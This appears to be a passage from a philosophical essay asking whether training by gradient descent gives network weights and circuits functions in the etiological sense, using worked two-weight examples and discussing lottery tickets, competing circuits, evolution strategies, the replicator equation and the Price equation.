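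So variation need not be blind for a trait to have a function. Garson's reasons for not requiring copying apply here too, since an effect can explain why a trait is still there however the trait arose. Blindness matters for explaining how something could become well adapted without foresight. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, call variation and selection the form of explanation best suited to cases where one thing fits another. If variation is already directed toward what works, then something has to explain the direction. Cziko objects that Lamarck's theory of evolution did not explain why exercise should make a muscle stronger rather than weaker. The direction of gradient descent can be explained, since people wrote the update rule and calculus explains why small steps lower the loss.

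Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* treats the two parts of Campbell's phrase as independent principles, a useful distinction for training. Goldstein and Levinstein are right that directed variation doesn't rule out function, but function also requires training to include something equivalent to selective retention.

Gradient descent doesn't select among the successive states of a single network, because it never compares two states and keeps the better one, even when the target is fixed. Gabora (2013) gives a different reason for denying that Picasso selected among his sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch affected the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches were not a generation of rivals from which he could select. Her reason doesn't apply to the two-weight example, where the target stays at 5 throughout. It has more force for a network like AlexNet,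 which sees a different batch of photographs at each step.

### A value that has not yet done anything

The first step of the two-weight example sets w2 to 1.0 by calculation. No earlier network in this training run had w2 at 1.0, so nothing a weight with this value did can be the reason w2 has it.

The calculation does depend on what the network actually did with weights (0, 0), which was to give the output 0, 5 too low. But that output was a bad effect of the old weights. The new value is there because the old one produced an error. It is as if zebras had stripes because flies bit plain zebras, although no striped zebra had ever met a fly.

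The slope itself is about an effect that has not happened, because backpropagation works it out without raising w2 to see. (Some programs instead estimate the gradient by running altered copies of a network and scoring them, in which case the copies really do act.)

One can still say that w2 is 1.0 because of what the change would do. Wright's formula applies to the first windscreen wiper in the same way. It had never cleared any water, but it was on the car because its maker expected it to. In training, a calculation takes the place of the maker's expectation. This reading excludes the leaking hose, because no calculation of the leak's effects put it there.

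The difference between actual and calculated effects matters most when the calculation is misleading. With a learning rate of 0.5, w2 goes from 0 to 5 because the slope indicates that raising it will lower the loss, but the loss rises. If calculated effects can give functions, this weight is for lowering the loss, although no weight with its value has done so. An artefact can have a function in this way, since a badly designed wiper that never works is still for clearing water. Millikan's derived proper functions also allow for this. But on both Millikan's and Neander's theories, the weight can't have the kind of function that hearts have, because that kind requires earlier hearts to have actually pumped.

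### Keeping a value because of what it does

Natural selection doesn't explain the origin of a trait by its past effects either. When the first striped zebra was born, stripes hadn't yet deterred any flies, so that effect can't explain why it had them. Past effects explain only why stripes persisted and spread. A defender of functions in networks can therefore concede that a weight's past effects don't explain how it got its value, and argue that they explain why the value persists. Once a weight has a value, the network uses it, and later training steps keep or correct it according to what it does.

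Shea's notion of stabilisation requires this kind of history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends his theory for language models because the theory does not require biological evolution.

An appeal to persistence doesn't work for the value 1.0, which lasted only one step. Goldstein and Levinstein say that configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained. But the program replaced (0.5, 1.0) just as it had replaced (0, 0), even though the loss had fallen. The smaller error only halved the next change, and training can be said to retain anything only when the changes become small.

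Suppose training has continued until the weights are (1, 2). They produce an output of 5, which makes the error and both slopes 0, so the next update leaves the weights unchanged. They stay the same because of the output they produced. This happens at every further step, so these values do acquire a history of persisting because of their effects.

One can check that the output matters by disturbing a weight. If a fault in the computer's memory changes w2 from 2 to 2.4, the next few steps go like this:

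| Steps after the fault | w1 | w2 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.24 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.16 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 2.12 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

The output returns toward 5, but the weights approach (0.84, 2.08) rather than (1, 2), because each step changes both weights, including the one the fault didn't alter. If the fault had changed the weights to (3, 1), the output would still have been 5 and training would have left them there. So training maintains the sum w1 + 2·w2 rather than either weight's value. If persistence gives anything a function here, it gives the pair of weights the function of producing 5 for this input. In larger networks, this kind of function is also more likely to belong to circuits than to single weights.

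An etiological theory requires the effects to have mattered in the past. It isn't enough that training *would* correct a fault. The effects did matter at (1, 2), because the program calculated the error from the actual output at every step. Training usually makes actual corrections in real networks too. Each batch of photographs pushes AlexNet's weights in a slightly different direction, and later batches can undo a change that made the network worse.

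How much history a trained weight has depends on when training stops. The run in the first section stopped after four steps at (0.9375, 1.875). The program never used those final values to calculate an error, so strictly speaking they had done nothing before training ended. A defender has to say that they are close enough to the previous values, (0.875, 1.75), to count as the same. That is reasonable for a network trained long after its loss levelled off, but much less so for one whose training stopped while its weights were still changing quickly.

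### A weight with nothing to do

We can give the network a third weight, w3, that starts at 0.7 and whose input is 0 in every training example. Training never changes it, just as it never changed the idle weight that inherited no function from the training program. When the other weights reach (1, 2), w3 has kept its value for longer than either of them, but it has never affected the output.

Persistence alone is not enough to give a weight a function. By that standard w3 would qualify best of the three, but it contributed 0 to every output, so it has no effect that could be its function. At this point all three slopes are 0, but for different reasons. The slopes for w1 and w2 are 0 because the error is 0, which is partly due to what w1 and w2 contribute to the output. The slope for w3 is 0 because its input is 0, and it would be 0 however large the error was, so if a fault changed w3 to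 1.1, training would leave it at 1.1.

If the network receives the input (1, 2, 1) after training, the same weight, w3, adds 0.7 to the output, making it 5.7. This differs from the answer the network gave in training, but w3 hasn't malfunctioned, because it never had a function. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step and so would gradually remove w3. A weight's persistence is therefore better evidence that it does something, but only in programs that use weight decay.

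A weight can also be useful and persistent without persisting because it is useful. Engineers sometimes freeze part of a network, so that training changes only the rest. A frozen weight may help to produce the right output every time, but it would have kept its value even if it had made every output wrong. Its usefulness may explain why the engineers froze it, which would be a matter of design, but not why it persisted through the training that followed.

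The requirement should therefore be that a part persisted *because* of its effect on the error. Referring to error also excludes the leaking hose, which had no target and therefore no error.

### When an early version helps to produce a later one

In the two-weight network, the closest thing to a history of usefulness is that a good output stops the weights from changing. Networks with layers can have a history more like the zebra's. One example has a single input and two weights in a row, w and then v, so its output is v × w × input. The input is 1, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. At the start w is 0.5 and v is 0, so the first layer is active but has no effect on the output.

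The error is −1. The slope for v is the error times the first layer's activity, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so v rises to 0.05. The slope for w is the error times v times the input, which is 0, so w doesn't change. At the second step the output is 0.025 and the error is −0.975. The slope for w is now −0.975 × 0.05, or about −0.049, so w rises to about 0.505. If w had started at 0 as well, neither weight would ever have changed.

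So the first layer's early activity led the second layer to start using it, which led training to strengthen the first layer. An edge detector in AlexNet could have a similar history. One of the random grids might at first have responded weakly to edges. Later layers could have come to rely on that response because it was informative about the labels, and training would then have sharpened the grid. What the early detector did would be part of why there is a better one now. Dretske's account more easily explained how training connects a detector than how it creates one, but in a layered network the two can happen together.

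The program still calculates every change, and no detector has to outperform another. But the calculation uses the activity the early detector produced, so the later detector isn't there only because of a prediction.

### Which "because" gradient descent satisfies

Wright's clause (a) requires that X be there because it does Z. Gradient descent doesn't satisfy this if it means that a weight first came to have its exact value because earlier weights with that value had done Z. The clause could also mean that the weight has its value because a calculation indicated that the change would help to do Z. Gradient descent does satisfy that reading, even when the calculation turns out to be wrong. But in that sense a new windscreen wiper is also there because it clears water, so Goldstein and Levinstein need more than this for the comparison with natural selection to support their conclusion.

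Gradient descent can also satisfy the clause through actual past effects. A group of weights may still be there because the outputs it helped to produce kept the error low, or a detector may be there in its present form because of what a weaker version did. Either is a real etiology, but training by gradient descent doesn't guarantee one, since the idle third weight went through the same training as the other two and had no such history.

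For Othello-GPT, one would therefore need to examine versions of the model saved during training, as well as find activity that tracks the board in the finished model. The earlier versions could show whether an early, imperfect form of that activity already improved the predictions, and whether later training kept or strengthened it for that reason.

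## Is there a population inside a network?

A group of weights can persist because of its effects without outlasting anything else. Garson argues that this isn't enough to give the group a function. It must also belong to a population of things of the same type that affect one another's chances of persisting by using a common resource. Gradient descent trains one network at a time, so any such population has to be inside the network. Its members might be single weights, subnetworks already present in the random starting weights, or circuits that form during training.

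### Two weights and one error

In the two-weight network, with input (1, 2) and target 5, how much one weight changes depends on the other's value. If training starts at (0, 0), w1 grows toward 1. If it starts at (0, 1.25), the output is already 2.5, and w1 reaches only 0.5. If it starts at (0, 2.5), the output is already 5, so the error is 0 and w1 never moves. So w1 grows less when w2 supplies more of the output at the start, because less error remains.

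One could call the error a common resource, because these weights grow only while there is an error to reduce, and each leaves less for the other by reducing it. The weights are also of the same type, so they meet most of Garson's conditions. But neither weight's survival is at stake. A weight that stays at 0 has missed a chance to grow, but it is still in the network and would start to grow at the next step if someone changed the target to 10.

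Training replaces values, so perhaps the members are values instead of weights. The first weight held 0, then 0.5, then 0.75, but these values never existed at the same time, so they can't have competed. w1 and w2 do hold values at the same time, but in this example those values last equally long. Both slopes contain the same error, so at each step either both values change or neither does.

In other networks, one value can outlast another. In the four-example network from the discussion of Dretske, w2 stayed at 0 while w1 increased. But w2 kept its value because its input carried no information about the target, not because that value did anything better than w1's. So values don't seem to form a population either.

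### Weight decay as erosion and as competition

Under weight decay, a weight lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring it. If every weight shrinks by 1 per cent a step, an unused weight falls to about 37 per cent of its original size after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and to less than 1 per cent after 500. The idle third weight from the previous section would fall from 0.7 to about 0.26 after 100 steps and to less than 0.005 after 500.

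With the same decay, the two-weight network settles near (0.98, 1.96), where its output is about 4.90. The remaining error of 0.1 raises each weight by as much as decay lowers it.

Weight decay can shrink weights almost to zero, but this doesn't mean that they compete. The idle weight would shrink just as fast if it were the only weight in the network, like a soft rock on Kingsbury's beach. Decay even helps w1 when training starts at (0, 2.5). As w2 shrinks, the network's error increases and w1 begins to grow, reaching about 0.6 after 100 steps. In this network, decay leads both weights to contribute to the output.

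The outcome differs in a network with layers. Suppose the inputs are again 1 and 2, but each is now multiplied by two weights in turn, and the output is the sum of the two results. The target is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and all four weights start at 0.5 and decay by 1 per cent a step. The shortfall is the target minus the output.

| Step | First route's contribution | Second route's contribution | Shortfall |
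|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At first both routes grow. The gradient raises each weight by 0.1 × shortfall × the route's input × the other weight in the route. The two weights in a route are equal here, so at each step the first route's weights grow by (0.1 × shortfall) of their current size and the second route's by (0.2 × shortfall). Decay removes 1 per cent of each weight per step, so growth offsets decay only when the shortfall is at least 0.1 for the first route and 0.05 for the second. The second route keeps growing until the shortfall is 0.05. At that level the first route's weights decay faster than they grow, so they shrink towards zero.

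This meets Garson's conditions about as well as the synapses on a muscle fibre do. Both routes existed, were of the same type, and contributed to the output. They depended on the same shortfall, and the second route used so much of it that the first could not last. Without the second route, the first would have settled at a contribution of 0.9 and stayed there. On Garson's theory, the second route would then have the function of supplying the output, because it outlasted a rival by doing so.

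The shortfall seems enough like a resource to satisfy Garson's definition, which requires only that using the resource affects others' ability to use it. One might object that neurotrophic factor is gone once a synapse takes it up, whereas the training program uses the whole shortfall to calculate the changes for both routes at the same step. But each route still reduces what is available to the other, if only at later steps. The comparison with neurotrophic factor also holds when the supply is kept up. If someone kept raising the target so that the shortfall stayed above 0.1, both routes would last, much as the bands in the visual cortex did not form when experimenters supplied extra factor.

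Weight decay by itself only shrinks weights, but it can produce differential retention when parts of a layered network could do the same work. A calculation with four weights can't show how often this happens in a network like AlexNet, but it does show that the absence of rival networks in gradient descent doesn't rule out rivals within a network.

### Pruning

Engineers often prune a trained network, removing its smallest weights so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Pruning does eliminate weights, but whether they compete for places depends on the rule. If the program removes every weight below 0.01, each weight stays or goes regardless of the others. If it keeps only the largest fifth, places are limited, so each weight that stays keeps another out.

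A pruning quota satisfies the condition about a shared resource, but it selects weights for their size. A weight might be large because training increased it to reduce the error, in which case it survives indirectly because of what it did. It might also have started large and never done anything. On Garson's theory, only the first weight would get a function from surviving, but pruning by size doesn't distinguish between the two.

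Pruning after training also comes too late to explain how training shaped the parts, and many networks are never pruned. Some methods prune during training instead. One, published by Guillaume Bellec and colleagues in 2018, trains a network with few connections and replaces any connection whose weight reaches zero with a new random one. This resembles Garson's cycle of synapses forming, being used and disappearing, except that a connection may be removed without having lost a competition with another.

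### Lottery tickets

The idea that training chooses among subnetworks owes most to Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random weights and record them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that are now smallest.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their recorded starting values and train this thinned network by itself.

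They usually repeated the procedure many times, removing a further share of the weights each round. One network, which classified handwritten digits, had 266,000 weights. With 21 per cent of them left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 3.6 per cent left, it still did about as well as the full network.

The starting weights mattered. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random weights, the 21 per cent network took 2.51 times as long to train as it had with its original weights, and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets because the initial random draw had happened to give their connections good starting weights.

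The experiments measured how well a subnetwork trains *alone*. The two-weight network shows that this implies little about what happened in the original training. After training from (0, 0) to (1, 2), one could remove the smaller weight, w1, reset w2 to 0 and train w2 alone. It would reach 2.5 and give the right output. But w1 could also give the right output alone by growing to 5, though it would take longer. In the original run, both weights grew and contributed to the output, and only the later pruning removed w1.

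Frankle and Carbin suggested that gradient descent seeks out a well-initialised subnetwork and trains it, but they called this an untested conjecture. They found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights, so the tickets were not finished circuits that training left alone. They note that this finding is hard to interpret, because they chose the tickets by keeping the largest weights, which favours weights that grew.

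Subnetworks are also hard to treat as members of a population. Almost any set of connections counts as a subnetwork, so each weight belongs to an enormous number of them, and changing one weight changes them all. If two subnetworks share nearly all their weights, one can't outlast the other in the way that one synapse can outlast another.

Later work also weakened the claim that the tickets are there from the start. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested larger image classifiers. When they thinned one of these, ResNet-50, and reset it to its starting weights, it reached 73.7 per cent accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. New random weights gave 73.4 per cent and randomly chosen connections gave 73.1, so the ticket had almost no advantage. When they instead reset the weights to their values from about 5.5 per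 cent of the way through training, the thinned network matched the full one. For the other large classifiers, an even earlier point was enough. In these networks, whatever the ticket preserves seems to have been produced by early training.

Two recent papers support the same conclusion. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extends the experiments to networks that have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Winning tickets did best overall, but in two common image classifiers, shuffling the surviving connections within each layer or drawing new starting weights gave comparable accuracy. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) reports that existing methods still have trouble finding tickets in larger networks. It also reports that a trained sparse network can stay in the same low-error region when only the signs of its weights and the settings of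 certain layers that rescale the signals are kept. A pattern of signs can be a good starting point for training, but it isn't a working part that could have outlasted another.

### Were the circuits there at the start?

Participants in a 2021 forum discussion, *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, disagreed over what it means for an untrained network to contain a circuit. The post's author doubts that a random network has any neuron that reliably responds to dogs, though one that responds to edges is more plausible. Others pointed to experiments in which removing connections from an untrained network, without changing any weight, makes it fairly accurate. In one experiment, the resulting network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

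The author replied that removing connections changes what the remaining neurons compute. If a network had many connections of different strengths between every two neurons, an engineer could turn it into almost any circuit by deleting the right ones, but it would be odd to say that all those circuits were already there. Before the deletion, a circuit that would later detect dogs receives so many other signals that it doesn't respond to dogs, so gradient descent has no tendency to strengthen it.

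This seems right for Garson's theory, since a part must be active to outlast others because of its activity. But a critic in the discussion fairly objected that a single neuron is too strict a test. If a weighted sum of several neurons already tracked dogs, gradient descent could easily find and use it. Something active would then have been present at the start, though there would still be no evidence that it had beaten a rival.

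The post suggests replacing subnetworks with a different set of tickets. If a large network's weights change only slightly in training, the tickets are all the functions that the network could approximately reach through such changes. For the two-weight network, every pair of weights is then a ticket, and (1, 2), (5, 0) and (3, 1) are all winners. This may be a good way to predict what training will find, but most of these networks never run, so they are possible outcomes rather than members of a population.

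The best evidence that something present in a network before training can lose to something else comes from very small networks. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained networks to evaluate logical formulas whose inputs come in groups of four. A neuron can detect a group by giving all four inputs positive weights. In an untrained network, some neurons already have three or four of these signs right by chance, so researchers can identify each near-detector and follow it through training.

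Near-detectors that started closer to the right pattern were more likely to become detectors. But some that started close disappeared, mostly on neurons that also had near-detectors for several other groups. In one run, a neuron was on course to detect four groups, but after training it detected only three, and a different neuron detected the fourth. Bebchuk and Shavit infer that near-detectors compete for room on a neuron, because a neuron that responds to too many groups gives a muddled signal.

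Here the near-detectors that were lost did exist beforehand, and the room on a neuron is a plausible common resource. But the experiment does not show that one near-detector's presence *caused* another's loss. Crowded neurons lost more near-detectors, but the experimenters did not remove the others from a crowded neuron to see whether one that had been lost would then survive. They also limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

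Bebchuk and Shavit's results give some support to both sides of the forum dispute, since precursors of the final detectors were present at the start, but pruning also helped build them. In one run, they trained a full network to find the largest quarter of its weights, then removed all the others from the *untrained* version. This thinned network was already right 85.6 per cent of the time, because removing the other weights had created many new detectors. Training then raised its accuracy to 96.3 per cent, close to the full network's 97.8.

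### Circuits that replace one another

Circuits that form during training are better candidates for members of a population than random subnetworks, because they can contribute to the network's output before other circuits displace them. In grokking, a well-known case, a network answers its training examples correctly long before it can handle new ones. Bebchuk and Shavit summarise a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues as finding that a circuit that works for new examples grows gradually, and that competing representations then quickly disappear in a cleanup phase.

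The two-route network behaves similarly, with the winner growing first and the loser fading afterwards. But this order alone doesn't establish that the winner's growth caused the loser to fade. Bebchuk and Shavit also cite a 2024 result that sparse subnetworks taken from the later phase generalise with much less delay. This might mean that memorised answers had been delaying generalisation, or only that the connections that mattered had already been found.

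The most detailed study of one strategy replacing another is Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character. One of the first two was always the same character as the third, written differently. The network could solve the task in either of two ways:

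- **matching**, which means finding the same character among the two examples and copying its label (in-context learning, in the usual terminology);
- **recall**, which means remembering from training which label goes with the third character, and picking that label out of the two on display.

To tell the two strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two examples. A network that matches gives the swapped label, while one that recalls gives the label from training. Early in training, matching produced most of the network's answers, even though it eventually lost. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and recall gradually took over.

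The network had two layers of attention heads, components that determine which items in a sequence to take information from. In the matching strategy, first-layer heads attend to the previous item, which connects each label to the character before it. As recall took over, these heads switched to the current item, while the second layer hardly changed. When the experimenters replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, those versions behaved much as before. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the shift to recall.

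The first-layer heads are a good candidate for a common resource. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so the more of it goes to the current item, the less is left for the previous one. The two strategies also share the second layer, but there they help each other. On data that only matching could solve, networks learned slowly from scratch but quickly when they started with the second layer of a network that had learned recall. This doesn't count against there being a population, since Garson allows members to help as well as hinder one another.

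Two parts of the evidence for competition are weaker than they look. Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model that reproduces the rise and fall of matching, but it includes a term that penalises having both strategies at once, so it shows only that competition could produce this pattern. They also found that a network that had fully learned recall never developed matching when they moved it to the ordinary data. Recall might have occupied the first layer, or it may have stopped helping, because in other experiments the second layer of such a network was by then too specialised to support matching.

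It is also unclear whether the two strategies were separate individuals. The same heads served first one strategy and then the other, so no heads were removed. At the level of heads, the change is transformational, like teaching a class to read. But one strategy lasted and the other didn't. If Garson is right that drug addiction can involve selection among behaviours without selection among synapses, changes within the heads don't rule out selection between the strategies.

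### Taking the rival away

Most of these findings have not been checked with the silencing test that the kitten experiments suggested. With the two routes, that test was easy to do on paper. In a real network, researchers could save a version in which both circuits are active and copy it. In one copy they would disable the circuit that eventually wins and keep it disabled. In another they would disable an unrelated part of similar size, since any damage might change the course of training. They would then continue training each copy on the same data in the same order.

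If the loser faded in both copies, it was only eroding, like the idle weight under decay. If it lasted only in the copy without its rival, the two parts affected each other's chances of lasting. To satisfy Garson, the researchers would also need to show that the parts did this by using a common resource. They could test this by adding neurons to Bebchuk and Shavit's networks, or first-layer heads to Singh and colleagues'. If the parts compete for that resource, adding more of it should let both last longer.

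Singh and colleagues found that matching fades much more slowly in larger networks. This would be expected if heads were scarce, but the larger networks also had more layers and a different training set-up. It would also be hard to remove recall without damaging matching, because the two strategies share a second layer. It might be possible to restrict some first-layer heads to attending to the current item and others to the previous one, and so control how many heads each strategy gets.

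Until someone does such experiments, the two-route network is the only case here in which parts shaped by gradient descent clearly meet Garson's conditions, and it is a calculation about four weights. The replacement of matching by recall probably meets them if strategies can be members of a population, and the crowded neurons may too. The weights that share an error compete only in the looser sense that one's growth limits another's. The lottery ticket experiments don't establish even this looser competition among subnetworks, because the experimenters removed the losers.

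## What the mathematical correspondences with natural selection show

Another argument for calling gradient descent selection is mathematical, and it doesn't require finding rivals inside a network. Some equations for natural selection have the same form as equations for gradient descent, and under certain conditions the two processes change a set of numbers in the same way. Whether this is a good reason to call both processes selection depends on how closely the equations match and on whether matching equations are evidence of matching causes.

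### Finding the gradient with four variants

Backpropagation finds the gradient of the two-weight network at (0, 0), which is (−5, −10), without running any other network. One can find the same gradient by running four altered copies, each with a single weight raised or lowered by 0.5:

| Variant | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 10.125 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 15.125 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 8 |
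| (0, −0.5) | −1 | 18 |

Raising w1 from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 15.125 to 10.125, so the slope for w1 is −5. The same change in w2 lowers the loss from 18 to 8, so the slope for w2 is −10. The match is exact because this loss depends on the square of the error. In most networks it would be approximate, and closer for smaller changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are again (0.5, 1.0).

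Engineers use a larger version of this calculation, called evolution strategies, and now apply it to language models too. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used it in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* to train networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. In each round, their program makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then adds up the noise, counting that of high-scoring copies more heavily, and moves the original weights by the result. Salimans and colleagues say the method would be "pure finite differences", the standard way of estimating a slope, if each copy differed in only one weight, as in the table.

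Random noise gives a rougher estimate. The pair (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4) has losses of 15.125 and 10.125, so an update based on this pair alone would lower w1, although following the gradient would raise it. Such errors cancel out only over many pairs. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) warns that the method needs many samples and works poorly with many weights. But Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that if the noise is small enough for the number of weights, the update converges to the ordinary gradient.

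Even if evolution strategies are selection, gradient descent may not be, although it makes the same update. Two procedures can reach the same result in different ways. A school, for example, can reach the same reading level by testing pupils for admission or by teaching them.

It is also doubtful that the four variants undergo selection. A program that kept only the best of them would continue from (0, 0.5). The combined update discards all four and continues from (0.5, 1.0), which isn't a copy of any of them. Nor does this point combine values from different variants, as a child combines genes from its parents, because no variant had a w2 of 1.0. And while a moth that birds eat before it breeds contributes nothing to the next generation, the worst variant, with a loss of 18, affects the update as much as the best one does, because the slope for w2 comes from comparing the two.

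Salimans and colleagues treat the population as a spread of possible weights around a centre, and each round inherits its centre from the round before. But the centre is a single set of weights that changes from round to round, so it raises the same problem as a single network.

### Multiplying shares and adding to weights

A closer match comes from the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. It describes a population of several types, each with a share of the total. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives it in a form that also covers strategies in a game, with payoff in place of fitness:

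rate of change of q = q × (u − ū)

Here q is a type's share of the population, u is its payoff, and ū is the average payoff. A type's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below.

Exponentiated gradient is a learning rule for weights that are positive and add up to 1. It multiplies each weight instead of adding to it:

new q = q × e^(ηu) ÷ total

In this rule η is the learning rate, u is how fast performance improves as that weight rises, and the total is the sum of q × e^(ηu) over all the weights, so that the new weights also add up to 1. Computer scientists also call this kind of rule multiplicative weights. It takes only a little algebra to get from it to the replicator equation:

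1. When η is small, e^(ηu) is close to 1 + ηu.
2. The total is then close to 1 + ηū, because the old weights add up to 1.
3. Dividing (1 + ηu) by (1 + ηū) gives roughly 1 + η(u − ū), if one ignores terms in η².
4. So q changes by about η × q × (u − ū), which is the replicator equation over a short time η.

*Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) derives a step-by-step version of the replicator equation by the same approximation. The match is exact if payoffs stay constant during the step, because types with constant payoffs grow exponentially.

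Ordinary gradient descent adds to each type's share instead of multiplying it, so it can increase the share of a type that starts at zero. If three types have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, subtracting their unweighted average, 2, from each payoff keeps the total share at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the third type's share then rises from 0 to 0.1 in one step, whereas a multiplicative rule would leave it at 0.

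| Type | Payoff | Share before | After multiplying | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Type C has the highest payoff, but its share is zero, and multiplication can't raise it. Selection has the same limit. If a wood contains no dark moths, birds can't make them more common by eating light ones, and a mutation has to supply the first. The additive rule, by contrast, gives C a share immediately. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) identifies this rule, the projection dynamic, as the counterpart of ordinary gradient descent for shares.

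The two-weight network starts with both weights at zero, so a multiplicative rule would never change them, but gradient descent changes both at the first step. Gradient descent can also turn a positive weight negative, whereas the share of any type of moth in a population can't fall below zero.

Both rules are cases of a general method called mirror descent. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as taking the step in a transformed version of the weights and then converting back. With no transformation, this is ordinary gradient descent. Taking logarithms first gives the exponentiated gradient, because adding to the logarithm of a weight multiplies the weight itself. The two rules are therefore related, but engineers normally train networks with gradient descent, and only the exponentiated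 gradient matches the replicator equation.

The correspondence is closer in networks with layers. In the example with two routes from input to output, each weight grew by a percentage of its current size, so a route whose weights were all zero would have stayed at zero. Each route's share of the output therefore roughly follows the replicator equation. Without weight decay, the first route's share falls from 33.3 to 32.3 per cent at the first step, compared with 32.2 per cent under the equation.

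But many things follow the replicator equation without undergoing selection. If someone has two savings accounts, one paying 2 per cent interest and the other 6, the second makes up a growing share of the total, as the equation predicts. Neither account affects the other, and nobody would say that selection favoured the second. The two routes through the network, by contrast, compete because they depend on the same remaining error. We can learn this only by looking at how the network works.

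*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that changes of belief under Bayes's rule follow the equation too. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and it lands heads. A fair coin had a one-in-two chance of landing heads and a two-headed coin was certain to, so their probabilities become one third and two thirds respectively. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero, like type C. Someone has become more confident in one hypothesis and less confident in another, but nothing has reproduced or died out.

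### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers any change in the average of a group. It splits the change into two parts:

change in average = (changes in shares × old values) + (new shares × changes in values)

Each part is a sum over all the types in the group. Biologists call the part due to changing shares "selection". They call the part due to changing values "transmission" because it covers differences between offspring and their parents.

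Sober's classroom example illustrates this. Suppose half the pupils read at a second-grade level and half at a fourth-grade level, so the average is 3. The school then changes its admissions so that a quarter read at a second-grade level and three quarters at a fourth-grade level, and teaching raises every pupil by one grade. The selection term is −0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. The transmission term is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. Together they raise the average from 3 to 4.5.

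A single network is a population of one, so its share of the population is 1 before and after every step. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore always 0, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1.0), which Lewontin would call transformational.

Selection can produce a similar change. Suppose the four variants from the table above reproduce, each leaving copies in proportion to 20 minus its loss, so that variants with lower losses leave more copies. The variant (0, 0.5) grows from a quarter of the population to about 42 per cent, while (0, −0.5) falls to 7 per cent. The average weights move from (0, 0) to about (0.087, 0.174), exactly in the direction gradient descent would take. A single network with a learning rate of about 0.0174 would move to the same point in one step. The change in the population is due entirely to selection, since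 no variant's weights have changed, whereas the change in the single network is due entirely to transmission.

Frank classifies gradient descent differently. He rewrites the Price equation as a general law in which every change is the sum of three things:

- a force, which is usually the slope of performance, multiplied by a metric, which sets how far a given force moves each weight;
- a bias, such as the pull toward zero from weight decay;
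- random noise.

For natural selection, the force and metric come from the selection term. The force is how steeply fitness rises with a trait, and the metric is how much the trait varies in the population. Frank then imagines the population shrinking toward a single point. The force becomes the ordinary gradient, but the variation shrinks to zero, so nothing would move. He therefore replaces the variation with another number, which for gradient descent is the learning rate. He argues that this is legitimate because the variation enters the equation only as a multiplier, so any other number can replace it.

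This is correct as mathematics and useful for comparing algorithms, and it lets Frank include natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the methods that engineers use to train networks. But it replaces variation among real individuals with a number that an engineer chose, and that difference matters to whether training is selection. Frank himself points out that a population with no variation in some direction can't improve in that direction, even where the gradient points that way, whereas the designer of an algorithm can choose a metric that allows the improvement.

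He also suggests that training on random batches makes a single network behave somewhat like a population, because the noise moves it through many slightly different sets of weights. But these sets exist one after another, and the program still never selects among them.

The Price equation can't show that two processes have the same causes, because it is true of any change in any average. Frank calls it tautological for this reason. Its selection term can be nonzero without selection in the ordinary sense. If a storm happens to kill a larger share of light moths than of dark ones, the proportion of dark moths rises and the term is not zero, although being dark did not help the survivors.

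Using the equation also requires first deciding what counts as an individual. In Sober's example of the fat and thin lizards, the selection term is 0 if the individuals are the lizards, but not if they are the lizards' cells. Frank describes a version for groups within groups, in which the transmission term at one level can contain selection at the level below. So although a network's change is all transmission, the circuits inside it may still compete with one another. One has to determine whether they do by other means before applying the equation to them.

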